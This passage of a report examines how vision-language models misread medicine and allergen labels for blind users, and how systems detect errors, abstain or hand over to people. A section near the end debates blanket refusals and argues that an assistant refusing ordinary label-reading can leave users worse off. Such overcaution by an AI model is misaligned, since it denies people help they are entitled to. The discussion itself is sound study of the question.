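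Probes can do much worse on unfamiliar material. Qwen's probe, when trained on the charts, maps and web pages, scored 76% on that dataset but averaged 54% on the other three. Agreement, with its threshold set on the same dataset, averaged 68% on those three. A probe trained on the broad OCR test transferred better, averaging 67%, compared with 63% for agreement. A developer building a probe for labels would therefore need a varied set of marked label photographs, including the blurred and badly framed ones that blind people take.

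The researchers also tested probes on four kinds of altered input, including hidden text, blur and questions about text that wasn't there. The probes' average abstention accuracy was 82.5%, which is encouraging for someone who asks about a warning the photograph doesn't show. But most answers to such questions are presumably wrong, so a system that always abstained might also have scored well.

More recently, researchers have also looked for ways to avoid the extra computation of repeated answers. *FaithSCAN* (2026), for example, uses a single run of the model to detect invented content in its answers about images.

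### When repeated answers agree on an error

Checking whether repeated readings agree works with closed models and needs no training, but it reveals an error only if the error varies between readings. If glare and the language prior lead the model to answer 100 mg every time, five identical answers are only weak evidence that the dose is correct.

In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked two recent models to read the same fields on invoices and order forms five times. Agreement among the five answers predicted whether a reading was correct with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.73. This was no better than the confidence the models stated in a single call, because many of the errors were the same in all five answers. This fits the earlier finding by Kelly and colleagues that a model gets some questions wrong on every attempt.

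A model's readings can be much more consistent than they are accurate. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) used the ordinary chat apps to give Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini eye charts of the letter E turned in different directions. On four of the charts, all 61 letters faced the same way. In the apps' fast mode, the models gave every letter on such a chart the same direction in 96% to 100% of trials, but their accuracy across all the E charts ranged from 43% to 97%.

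Gemini had the lowest accuracy but was still consistent in 96% of trials. On the chart where every E pointed up, Gemini and Claude got none right in fast mode, and Claude usually answered "down". The models' errors clustered in one direction.

The 96% to 100% refers to identical letters within one answer, not to repeated answers to the same question. A model might simply continue a pattern once it has written the first few directions. The study is therefore a general warning about consistency, and the invoice results are more direct evidence about repeated answers.

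A system can check a reading by changing the picture slightly and reading it again. In *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models read an image of a word and four copies that were slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled. Their system releases the most common reading if at least half of the usable readings match it exactly and the others aren't too different, and otherwise withholds it. On 3,000 words, 77% of LLaVA-Phi3's released readings were exactly right, compared with 13% of the withheld ones.

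The method separates good readings from bad ones, but 23% of the released readings still contained an error. Its advantage over token probability depended on the model. At about the same coverage, the average character error rate for LLaVA-Phi3 was 8% with altered copies and 31% with a probability threshold. For GLM-OCR, a specialised reading model, the rates were 4.0% and 4.4%. The five readings took 4.5 times as long as one. A decimal point that glare has wiped out would be missing from all five copies, so the method might not catch the error.

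Comparing different models may reveal more than running one model repeatedly. In the eye-chart study, the researchers took the most common answer across all models, modes and operators as a consensus. Each model's rate of agreement with the consensus had a correlation of 0.998 with its accuracy, across eight combinations of model and mode. This result is partly circular, because each model's answers helped to form the consensus. The method also works only where most of the answers are right, and models that learned from similar text may all expect the same common dose and so make the same mistake.

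### Checking the photograph

Some photographs are so poor that the model's own signals no longer reliably show when a reading is doubtful. In Ferdous's test, severe darkness cut Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 99% to 22%, but its average token probability fell by only 0.06. The AUROC dropped to 0.62, which was indistinguishable from chance in such a small sample. Ferdous concludes that software should check the image before the model reads it.

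A common measure of sharpness is the variance of the Laplacian, which is higher for crisp print than for blurred print because brightness changes more abruptly between neighbouring pixels. The system has to check the critical field itself, because a sharp brand name can raise the score for a whole photograph in which the strength is unreadable. Kumar measures sharpness in the small area around each value, as do Jin and colleagues, who also measure contrast, the amount of ink and the height of the letters.

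A sharp photograph can still omit the text that matters, so software can check whether the expected parts of the label are present. For an ingredients list, it could look for the heading at the start and for whatever normally follows the list, such as storage instructions. If the text runs into the edge of the picture before those instructions appear, the list is probably incomplete. This check can't detect a separate allergen statement on the far side of a jar.

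### A second OCR engine

A dedicated OCR program is a useful check on a vision-language model because it tends to make different mistakes. In the test of Greek and Arabic books described earlier, Karamolegkou and colleagues also altered some of the printed characters. All five vision-language models then departed further from the printed text than either OCR program did. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) gives examples of a new OCR program copying deliberate misspellings that vision-language models corrected, though these examples come from the program's developers.

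Suppose a vision-language model misreads 2% of medicine strengths and an OCR program misreads 5%. If the errors are independent and the two give the same wrong answer one time in ten when both are wrong, they will agree on a wrong strength only once in 10,000 labels. They will disagree on about 7% of labels, and the vision-language model will be right in most of those cases. Real errors aren't independent, because glare or a crease affects both systems, so the true rate of shared errors would be higher. A missed decimal point is a likely shared error.

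Kumar tested whether a second engine helps detect errors among 267 invoice fields that GPT-4o had extracted. A classifier that used only signals from a separate OCR engine, such as whether the extracted value appeared in the OCR text, had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o's average token probability and 0.74 for agreement among five answers. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on examples and the other two scores weren't. A similar classifier trained on token probabilities reached 0.88, and combining all the signals gave 0.93.

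Jin and colleagues combined even more signals: image quality, OCR agreement, the usual position of each field on the page, format rules and a second vision-language model. AUROC rose to between 0.91 and 0.997 across three collections of documents. With errors limited to 10% of accepted fields, the system could accept 49% to 72% of all fields, compared with at most 7% when it relied on the models' own confidence. An error rate of 10% is much too high for doses, and under a stricter limit the system would accept fewer fields. Position signals were the most informative group because invoices follow templates, and they help less with a photograph of a crumpled packet.

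### Drug names and plausible doses

Checking a reading against a list of drug names can catch a name that isn't a real medicine, but not a real name read in place of another, such as hydroxyzine for hydralazine. These names differ only in the three letters between "hydr" and "zine". If a crease hides those letters, the system can search the list for names that fit the visible ones and find that the label could mean either drug.

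Searching a list of drug names becomes dangerous if the software silently substitutes the closest match. Like a language prior, this turns an obviously garbled word into a believable drug name. The software should use the list to flag a doubtful reading without changing it.

A system can check doses in a similar way. Levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, comes in tablets measured in micrograms, so a reading of "50 mg" almost certainly has the wrong unit. A daily limit would also catch the label that told a patient to inject liraglutide three times a day. However, a range check can't detect a mix-up between 200 mg and 400 mg ibuprofen tablets, because pharmacies sell both. It can also wrongly flag unusual doses that a doctor chose deliberately. As with names, replacing an unusual dose with a typical one would create the error that the check should prevent.

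Some labels contain figures that must agree. If a pharmacy label gives 28 tablets, two a day, for 14 days, misreading any one number makes the three inconsistent. On food packages, the energy in kilojoules should be about 4.2 times the energy in kilocalories. Jin and colleagues similarly checked that the net amount plus tax equalled the total on invoices. Their content rules and the comparison with a second model together accounted for about an eighth of the combined score. Rules like these take little computation and are easy to explain, but they cover few fields and cannot detect that a system has missed the word "peanut" in an ingredient list.

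### Barcodes and product databases

A barcode can identify a product without any reading of the print, and it has a built-in error check that words lack. In the common 13-digit format, software multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds the results, and the total must be a multiple of 10. Any single misread digit makes the check fail. Reading an 8 as a 3, for example, changes the total by 5 or 15. A barcode that scans successfully is therefore very unlikely to have been misread.

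The weak point of a barcode lookup is the database record, which may not match the packet. A manufacturer may add milk powder to a biscuit and keep the same barcode, while the record still shows the old recipe. Or the record may be up to date, but the packet has been in a cupboard since before the recipe changed. A system can't detect either mismatch from the barcode or from a confidence score for the scan.

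An empty allergen field is also doubtful, because it may mean that the product contains none of the listed allergens or only that nobody filled it in. A system that treats both as "no allergens" will report a product as allergen-free when the data is missing.

The record is most useful when compared with the photograph. The system should report any allergen listed in either one, and any disagreement between them. If the packet lists milk and the record doesn't, the system should never use the record to rule milk out. A year-old record is weaker evidence than one from last week.

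The barcode on a manufacturer's medicine box can confirm the drug and its strength, but it doesn't contain the doctor's directions for a particular patient. Those are on the pharmacy's label, which someone still has to read.

### A prescription reader that combines several checks

Jayaraman's phone app, whose failures with sloping handwriting came up earlier, combines several of these checks. An OCR program reads the photograph, and the app rejects the image if the program's average confidence for the page is below 0.87. A small language model then lists the medicines. Fixed rules delete any name that matches a known clinic or form word, or that the model copied from the examples in its instructions. They also delete any name that doesn't appear in the OCR text on a line that looks like part of a prescription. Matching the output to the text is called grounding. The app turns what remains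 into a suggested reminder, which the user can accept or dismiss.

With no gate and no rules, the model suggested 45 medicines that weren't on the prescriptions. Deleting known non-medicine words reduced this to 25, and the full rules and the gate reduced it to one. The remaining one was "TAB ACEC2OFENAC", with a 60-day duration taken from the next medicine's line. A drug-name list might have stopped it, but Jayaraman didn't test one.

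The rules removed no correct medicines, but the model had found only 6 of the 76 medicines in the 49 photographs, so there were few to remove. In a later test with better OCR, the rules deleted correct answers. The model wrote "Nitrofurantoin", but the OCR text had "Nitrofurantonin", so the exact match failed. A looser match kept the drug but also let through "CETI R121 NE" from a larger language model.

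The gate performed poorly. It accepted 36 of the 49 photographs (73% coverage), but in 15 of those 36 the OCR text contained no readable drug name (42% selective risk). It also rejected 6 of the 27 photographs in which a drug name was readable. The cause is the averaging problem again. If 400 characters of a page have a confidence of 0.97 and a 20-character drug line has 0.30, the average is 0.94, and the page passes.

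Jayaraman also tried a simpler test that accepts a photograph if the software finds at least one prescription line. It would have accepted 34 photographs, including all 27 with a readable drug name, and cut the selective risk to 21%. With so few documents, the improvement could be due to chance.

A safeguard that took frequencies and durations from nearby text caused seven of the eight dosing errors mentioned earlier. In one case, it changed atorvastatin from once to twice a day because its search reached the line for metformin. In another configuration, it corrected ten fields and introduced an error in one. Marking the mismatch as doubtful and leaving both figures visible would have been safer.

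In November 2026, Jayaraman replaced much of the app. The new version uses the tilted crops and larger model described earlier. It also rereads the prescription lines from the image and looks for each drug's figures only on that drug's line. The share of medicines found rose from 8% to 67% overall, and from 19% to 100% on typed prescriptions. Every medicine the app suggested was on the prescription, though 3 of the 51 it found had a wrong frequency or duration. The median time per photograph rose from about 12 seconds to 61.

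The new version missed 25 of the 45 handwritten medicines, but 21 of those were readable and were missed because the old gate had rejected their photographs. Without the gate, the app would have found 41, still with no invented ones. Jayaraman kept the gate's threshold as a precaution. A threshold that suits one model or OCR program can be badly wrong for its replacement, so developers need to set it again whenever they change either one.

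The test used only 15 prescriptions. One person supplied the handwriting, built the app, chose the improvements after seeing the photographs, and marked the results. There was no separate test set. None of the roughly 50 suggestions was an invented medicine, but even if the suggestions were independent, that result would be compatible with a true invention rate of 6%.

Jayaraman designed the rules to leave out a medicine when in doubt, reasoning that the user still has the paper prescription. A blind user can't check the paper, so if the app leaves out one of three medicines without saying so, they hear what sounds exactly like a prescription for two.

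## When to answer, ask for another photo, hand over to a person or decline

Once a system has estimated how likely a reading is to be wrong, it has to decide what to tell the user. The decision also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

### How sure an assistant must be to say "no nuts"

Suppose a system estimates, from everything it has read, that a product contains nuts with probability p. If the assistant says "no nuts" and is wrong, an allergic person may eat them. Call the cost of that error M. If it says "contains nuts" and is wrong, the person gives up a snack they could have eaten, at a cost of F. The expected costs of the two answers are:

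"no nuts": p × M

"contains nuts": (1 − p) × F

"No nuts" has the lower expected cost when:

p < F / (M + F)

Suppose a missed allergen is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The assistant should then say "no nuts" only when the chance of nuts is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. For someone whose lips itch after eating nuts, the ratio might be 50, which gives a threshold of about 2%. For someone who has nearly died from eating them, the ratio could be far above 1,000.

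Suppose that 20% of the products a person checks contain nuts, and that the model misses the nuts in 3% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 products, 20,000 contain nuts, and the model answers "none" for 600 of them. It also answers "none" for 79,200 of the 80,000 products without nuts. So when the model answers "none", the chance that the product contains nuts is 600 in 79,800, or about 0.75%. More than 99% of these answers are right, but the risk is still seven and a half times the threshold.

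A second reading can help, depending on how many of the first reading's misses it catches.

| Readings that found no nuts | Chance of nuts | Low enough to say "no nuts"? |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.75% | No |
| Two, and the second repeats half of the first one's misses | 0.38% | No |
| Two, and the second repeats 13% of them | 0.10% | Only just |
| Two with independent errors, so the second repeats 3% of them | 0.02% | Yes |

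The second reading has to catch about 87% of the first reading's misses to bring the risk below the threshold. Rereading the same photograph is unlikely to do this, because the errors in the two readings are correlated. A photograph of the other side or a database record is a better second check.

The threshold also determines how accurate a single reading must be. If 20% of products contain nuts, the model can miss nuts in no more than 0.4% of the products that contain them. To be reasonably sure of that, researchers would have to test about 750 packages that contain nuts without a miss. The requirement is looser when fewer products contain nuts. If only 2% do, a "none" from the original model leaves a risk of 0.06%, which is below the threshold. The same answer can therefore be safe enough for one user and not for another, and the assistant rarely has the information to tell them apart.

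Besides saying "no nuts" or "contains nuts", an assistant can say that it couldn't settle the question and suggest a better source, which takes the user some effort, H. Saying "no nuts" then makes sense only if p × M is also less than H. If asking a shop assistant is a tenth as much trouble as giving up the snack, and the shop assistant gives the right answer, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. Even the two independent readings in the table would not meet it. Saying "no nuts" is therefore hardest to justify when the user can easily ask a reliable person nearby.

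### Doses and warning signs

Doses have no equivalent of skipping the snack, because too little medicine can also do harm. The system has to compare each dose it might read out with each dose that might be on the label:

expected cost of reading out dose a = Σ P(d) × C(a, d)

Here P(d) is the probability that the label gives dose d, and C(a, d) is a score for how bad it is to hear a when the label gives d. Suppose a faint mark on a bottle may be a decimal point, so the dose is either 2.5 ml or 25 ml. Let the score be 1,000 for a tenfold overdose, 50 for a tenth of the right dose, and 2 for a call to the pharmacist.

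| What the system believes | Read out 2.5 ml | Read out 25 ml | Call the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% likely to be 2.5 ml | 1 | 980 | 2 |
| 98% likely to be 25 ml | 49 | 20 | 2 |

The system is equally confident in both rows, but it should read out the dose only in the first, so a single confidence threshold for all doses can't separate them. The right response also depends on the medicine, so the assistant can't always read out the lower figure "to be safe". For an epilepsy drug, a tenth of the right dose might be as dangerous as ten times the right dose. If so, the assistant should suggest calling the pharmacist in both cases.

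For warning signs, the cautious default is to stop, but there is little time because the user may keep walking while the assistant waits for a better photo. If walking into a hazard is 500 times as bad as a needless detour, the assistant should warn whenever the chance of a hazard is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. If the word "danger" is legible, the assistant should therefore announce it at once and read the rest of the sign afterwards.

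However, if an assistant applied such a low threshold to every sign, it could give so many false warnings that users would start to ignore the real ones too. This is a reason to set the threshold higher. Stopping also doesn't help when the assistant is unsure which way the arrow on an emergency exit sign points, because a person leaving a burning building has to choose a direction.

### The possible responses, in order

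The responses below are ordered by how much they give the user, from a full answer to the least. An assistant can combine them, for example by reading the legible part of a label and asking for a photo of the rest.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read the text word for word | The whole relevant text is in view and legible | A complete ingredients list, with its "may contain" line |
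| Read it with a marked gap | Part is doubtful and the rest is still useful | A list with one ingredient under a crease |
| Guide another photograph | A better picture could settle the doubt | A list that runs off the right-hand edge |
| Consult a database | A record could hold the missing fact | The manufacturer's list for a jar with a torn label |
| Hand off to a person | An error could do harm and the doubt remains | A strength that stays blurred after two attempts |
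| Decline | The label cannot answer the question, or every other source has failed | Whether it is safe to take two medicines together |

Reading a label word for word keeps the assistant from turning "may contain peanuts" into "contains peanuts" or "no peanuts". The assistant still needs the threshold, because an allergic person who hears a list with no nuts in it will conclude that the product contains none. It must therefore know that the list is complete before reading it without a caveat.

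Marking an unreadable word as "unclear" works well in an ingredient list, because the listener can still use the rest. Someone checking for any milk can stop as soon as they hear "whey powder". In a dose, a gap can make the rest useless or dangerous, since a listener who hears "take, unclear, ml twice a day" may fill in the number from memory. When a dose is in doubt, the assistant should usually go straight to asking for another photo or handing over to a person.

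Asking for a new photograph takes little effort if the instruction is specific. *Use Lookout to explore your surroundings*, Google's help page for its app for blind people, tells users to rotate the phone or change the distance when text isn't clear. Lookout also alerts users when it detects no text, and for food packages it tells them to turn the product slowly in front of the camera. The help page for Be My AI, made by the company Be My Eyes, says the app requests another picture if the first is out of focus or off-centre, and turns on the flash in low light. Users can also ask whether a particular item is in the picture, a good way to check whether an ingredients list is complete.

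ChatGPT, by contrast, "will do its best" to interpret an unclear image, though the result may be less accurate, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*. The FAQ also lists small text, rotated text and non-Latin scripts among the model's weaknesses, so the model is least reliable on the kinds of photographs that a blind person or a traveller is likely to take. A new photograph won't help if the model misread text that was already sharp. After two or three failed attempts, the assistant should move on to another source.

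Some medicine packages can already be looked up in a database by barcode. When a person scans a Haleon product with Microsoft's Seeing AI, the app reads the packaging information aloud. Healthcare Packaging's *Haleon, Microsoft Enhance Product Accessibility for Vision Impaired* reports that this works for more than 1,500 Haleon products in the United States and Britain. An assistant can skip the barcode lookup when the question is about a prescribed dose, which the barcode doesn't give.

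### When a person takes over

A person can check an AI's answer only against what they can see. Aira, a company that employs visual interpreters for blind people, offers a free service called Aira Verify. According to Aira's *In Case You Missed It*, an interpreter receives the user's pictures and questions, along with the AI's answers, and checks whether the answers are correct. This should catch a misread digit, but the interpreter can't see a warning on a side of a jar that the user didn't photograph. In a live call, the interpreter can ask the user to turn the jar, but Aira charges by the minute unless the user is in a place or on an offer that covers the cost.

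Be My Eyes lets users switch from the AI to a live video call with a sighted volunteer. It serves only people who are blind or have low vision, so a sighted migrant who can't read the label's language isn't eligible. That person needs a pharmacist, a shop assistant or a friend who can read the language. Unlike a volunteer, a pharmacist can check the pharmacy's own record of the prescription, which doesn't depend on the photograph.

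Handing over to a person can considerably reduce a user's privacy. Under Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026), users consent to the company recording their video calls, and the company advises them not to share health information or addresses. A pharmacy label always shows the medicine and usually has the patient's name on it. The company's help page recommends asking a trusted friend or relative about sensitive personal information, but some people would rather a stranger knew about their medicine than someone close to them.

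### Keeping "unresolved" apart from "no"

Two South African systems from 2026 show how software can avoid treating a failure to find something as evidence that it isn't there. One, described earlier, checks whether foods would need a warning symbol under draft regulation R3337. It searches the ingredients text for added sugar, sodium, saturated fat and artificial sweeteners, and records each as "yes", "not detected" or "uncertain". Nagayi and colleagues state that "not detected" does not prove absence. If the photographs show no ingredients list, the system records the evidence as unavailable.

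The system then gives one of four results: the product meets the criteria for a warning, meets none of them, needs review by a person, or has insufficient evidence. Missing or conflicting evidence leads to one of the last two. The system abstains based on fixed rules about which facts it must have, not on a confidence score. During development, the researchers dropped the vision-language model Phi-3.5-Vision because it confidently matched nutrients with figures from the wrong rows.

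The other system checks foods against South Africa's legal limits on sodium. *A Conservative OCR-Enabled Workflow for R214 Sodium Screening* (Nagayi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and compares it with a vision-language model working alone. The limits differ among 13 kinds of food, so the system has to identify the product, its sodium content, and whether that figure is per 100 g or per serving. If any of these is unclear, it marks the product for review. Both studies used 442 products in 3,929 photographs. The table shows how many products each system left unresolved.

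| System | All 442 products | 60 products checked by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Warning symbols, OCR and rules only | 359 (81.2%) | 29 (48.3%) |
| Warning symbols, with a vision-language model for unresolved evidence | 265 (60.0%) | 21 (35.0%) |
| Sodium limits, combined system | 139 (31%) | 47 (78%) |
| Sodium limits, vision-language model alone | 31 (7%) | 24 (40%) |

The two groups of 60 are not comparable because the warning-symbol group excludes products that people couldn't judge, while the sodium group deliberately includes uncertain cases. The combined sodium system's 31% unresolved rate also makes it look more decisive than it was. It classed 290 of the 442 products as outside the regulation and left 139 of the other 152 (91%) unresolved.

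This caution prevented some errors but left many products without a verdict. In the hand-checked sodium group, people could pass or fail 47 products. The combined system passed or failed only 13 of those, and 12 of its verdicts matched theirs. The model alone directly contradicted people's verdicts three times, compared with once for the combined system.

The model alone also classed 16 of the 60 products as outside the regulation, while people classed only 5 that way. Such an answer doesn't look like an abstention, but a wrongly excluded product never gets a sodium check. An allergen app could fail in the same way by misclassifying a food packet as non-food or an ingredients list as other small print.

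In the warning-symbol study, adding a vision-language model raised the number of products that triggered no warning from 12 to 62 and the number that met the criteria from 71 to 115. Reassuring verdicts therefore rose more in proportion. The researchers checked only a sample of the products by hand, and in that sample the system cleared no product that needed a warning.

Allergens are harder to check than sugar or sodium, because a nutrition table gives a figure for sugar but not for peanuts. They are more like artificial sweeteners, for which "no warning" presumably means that a word search found nothing. The human reviewers applied a better standard, under which they could rule out the relevant ingredients when the declaration was complete and readable, even if the nutrition figures were missing. An allergen assistant could do the same and give one of three answers: it found the allergen,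 it read a complete list without finding it, or it could not check.

### What providers tell their users

Developers have warned against these uses since the products first appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a trial of Be My AI that began with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers and grew to 16,000. One tester reported that the app had "very confidently" described a menu item that wasn't there. Be My Eyes was already warning people not to rely on the app to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street. OpenAI considered the model unfit for any medical function.

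Be My Eyes requires people who use Be My AI to agree not to rely on it to read a prescription dosage or to check food for something they are allergic to. This requirement took effect on 12 February 2026 for new users and on 1 March for existing ones. Be My Eyes also says on its help page that it is not safe to rely on the app for medicine bottles.

Be My Eyes strongly urges anyone who breaks the rule to have a human review the result before acting on it. But its terms contradict this advice by prohibiting the use of any of its services, including calls to volunteers, for critical purposes that could affect health or safety. Someone who followed every rule could not use the app to check an allergen, either with the AI or with a volunteer.

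Most other warnings are too general to help someone holding a particular packet. In its terms, Microsoft (2025) describes its Copilot assistant as "for entertainment purposes only" and tells people not to rely on it for important advice. ITPro reports that the company called the entertainment wording a leftover from an earlier product and promised to update it. An August note from Microsoft (2026) advises people to review all content before acting on Copilot's responses, which a blind person can't do with a photographed label. Google's help page for Lookout explains that blur, poor light and covered text can affect results, but it doesn't warn about medicines or allergens.

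In *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision*, Meta promotes its glasses for reading text and living more independently, and offers calls to Be My Eyes volunteers in 21 markets. But in the safety guide for one model, the Ray-Ban Display, Meta warns against using the glasses for "critical or life-saving activities". The guide also tells people who use the walking directions to follow posted signs when the two disagree, though a blind wearer may be using the glasses to read those signs.

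OpenAI and Anthropic also have rules for developers who build on their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar developers from offering tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The policies also forbid automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets extra requirements for uses with a higher risk of harm to individuals. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, the version in force since 12 November 2026 requires that a qualified person review AI recommendations in medicine and that the use of AI be disclosed.

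None of these rules clearly covers reading a label aloud. Transcribing "take one tablet twice a day" is probably neither tailored advice nor a recommendation, but telling someone they may take another tablet now could well be both. A developer who wants to stay within the rules therefore has another reason to limit the app to the words on the label.

### Should an assistant refuse outright?

One argument for a blanket ban is that users can't tell a wrong dose from a right one. A ban is also easy to remember and doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors. People who follow it will go to a pharmacist or a sighted relative, who will usually be more reliable. If an app reads doses well most of the time, people might stop asking anyone else.

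Providers also have a legal motive for these warnings. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes similar disclaimers about legal advice as a way for AI companies to shift liability to users. This doesn't make the warnings wrong, but a company can benefit from a ban even if it protects nobody.

Bans in terms of service probably don't change what people do. Nearly half of the respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues relied mainly on AI alone for medicine labels, despite such warnings. Their behaviour suggests that many want the app's best reading, with any uncertainty made clear. An unenforced ban may be the worst arrangement, because people still get the readings while the company has less reason to test and improve a use it forbids.

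An app that actually refused would also cause problems. Marc Powell, a blind man whom Microsoft interviewed about buying medicines, usually has to ask a shop employee to read the packaging to him, which can feel intrusive. At home he asks his partner, who has partial sight and can't always read the small print either. Otherwise he searches the internet or waits for a relative to visit. A refusal could leave him waiting hours for an answer and having to let another person know what he takes.

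Whether a refusal makes people safer depends on what they do next. Suppose an app gives the wrong dose 5% of the time, a pharmacist 0.5% and a person's memory 15%. If everyone who meets a refusal rings the pharmacist, the refusal prevents nine in ten of the errors. If 40% rely on memory instead, 6.3% of people end up with the wrong dose, which is worse than with the app. With these made-up rates, refusing does more harm than good once about 31% of people fall back on memory. The main worry behind a ban is that people won't ring the pharmacist if the app gives an answer, and the calculation assumes that nobody does.

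A better policy is to decline to draw a conclusion when the evidence is too weak, but still tell the user what the label clearly shows and offer a way to reach a person. For example, an assistant could read out the visible half of a biscuit's ingredients list but decline to call the biscuit safe. The trial of Be My AI offers a precedent. Testers repeatedly asked the app to describe faces, which raised privacy concerns, and OpenAI began to design a version that would describe people without naming them.

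An outright refusal makes more sense when a partial answer would be as dangerous as a wrong one and help is close by. If the assistant still can't read the number of millilitres on a baby's medicine after several photographs, and the pharmacy is open, it should not give a number. It should say which part of the label it can't read and offer to call the pharmacy.

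## How to word uncertainty so that the user acts on it

An assistant that shares a doubtful reading has to express the doubt, and some wordings are much more useful than others. The table shows five ways to hedge the reading of a box of 200 mg tablets with glare over the first digit.

| Form | Example | What the listener can do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes", under every answer | Decide beforehand which questions not to ask |
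| General hedge | "I'm not sure, but it looks like 200 mg" | Check this answer more carefully than others |
| Probability | "There's an 80% chance that it's 200 mg" | Weigh the risk, if the figure is calibrated |
| Marked gap | "The strength ends in 00 mg, but glare hides the first digit" | Take another photo, or ask someone to read one digit |
| Alternatives | "It's either 100 mg or 200 mg" | Compare both with the strength they were prescribed |

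The assistant can say which part of the label it couldn't read, so that the listener knows what to fix, or list the possible readings, so that they know what is at stake. However, someone who expects 100 mg may hear "100 or 200" as confirmation, and the true strength may be neither.

A probability is useful only if the listener knows what it refers to. If an app calls its reading of dosing directions "90% accurate", that could mean that one word in ten is wrong or that there is a 90% chance that every word is right, which are very different risks for someone taking the medicine.

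### Warnings about AI in general

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested general warnings on 500 US adults. Everyone read five ready-made conversations in which ChatGPT answered health questions, such as how to cope with arthritis. For 116 people, the only warning was "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first went through a set of cards, each describing one risk of AI with an example of a bad answer.

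The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about AI in general. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. The confidence score was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Every group in the study saw some warning, so the study can't show whether the usual one-line disclaimer has an effect.

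If an app misreads one of ten labels, a warning that users read in advance can't help them identify which one. At best, it makes them warier of all ten, including the nine the app read correctly.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A hedge attached to one answer can do more. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people can't answer from memory. Some saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems"). Everyone could also search the web.

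| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, half with a first-person hedge | 75% | 73% |
| AI answers, half with an impersonal hedge | 78% | 68% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. But when the AI was wrong and hedged, about half the participants still gave its wrong answer. People without the AI got the same questions wrong only 35% of the time.

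First-person hedges also seem to have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without hedging, 44% of the people who saw first-person hedges on other answers got the question right, compared with 33% of those who never saw a hedge. The people who saw first-person hedges were also less inclined to use the system again, which is a drawback if they would guess instead.

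The experiment differs from label reading in ways that could make the effect of hedging larger or smaller. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other, and people might respond more strongly to hedges that signalled a likely error. On the other hand, participants could look up the answer, and those in the first-person group were more likely to do so after a hedge (34%, against 23% without one). A blind person can't search the web for what is printed on the bottle in their hand. The researchers also did not set out to recruit blind people, and no participants were asking about their own health.

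Participants also disagreed about why the AI hedged. Most thought it could not find a good answer, but a few suspected that it was avoiding liability or that its makers had restricted what it could say about medicine. Someone who takes a hedge for legal boilerplate has little reason to act on it. A specific reason, such as "Glare covers the first digit", is harder to dismiss as boilerplate because it applies only to the user's photograph.

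### Letting blind users hear the disagreement

An assistant can also let the user hear where several readings of the same picture differ. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this with 15 screen reader users, nine totally blind and six with some light perception. The researchers chose nine difficult pictures, six taken by blind people, and gave each an imaginary scenario, such as finding an unknown bottle. Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable.

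They got one AI description for a third of the pictures and nine for another third, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the rest, they got a single description that software had merged from the nine, with the variants side by side ("red, pink or magenta") and a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed.

| What participants got | Claims flagged per picture | Flags on claims that were right | Reliability rating out of 7 |
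|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5 of 24 | 5.8 |
| Nine separate descriptions | 2.24 | 17 of 101 | 4.8 |
| Merged description and summary | 2.62 | 13 of 118 | 3.9 |

People who heard the variations flagged four to five times as many claims. They also raised more false alarms, but these made up a smaller share of their flags. Some of the increase is due to nine descriptions containing more errors than one. The researchers had also told participants to look for errors, and people rarely look for them when they only want to know what is in a tin.

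When participants received a single description, they mostly objected to missing details. One complained that the description of a medicine left out the dose and the ingredients, which were "actually what I want". Conflicting descriptions gave them something more definite to check. Another participant pointed out that if one model calls a bottle square and another calls it round, the person holding it can check by touch and then knows which model to doubt.

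Thirteen of the 15 found the nine descriptions too much to take in with a screen reader, and eleven liked the summary best. They disagreed on how to express the level of agreement between models: five preferred to hear which models supported a claim, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indication, and two chose phrases such as "moderately supported". Kim, Liao and colleagues note that earlier research found people often prefer words to numbers, so using one style for everyone would be unwise.

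The percentages in this prototype measured how many of the nine descriptions agreed, not how likely they were to be right. "All three models read 200 mg" would therefore be safer wording than "100%".

At the end, participants tried the system on their own pictures, and 14 of the 18 pictures involved high stakes, including health. This was the only part of the study with real tasks, and the researchers collected opinions on it but did not count errors.

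### Pharmacists with an AI second opinion

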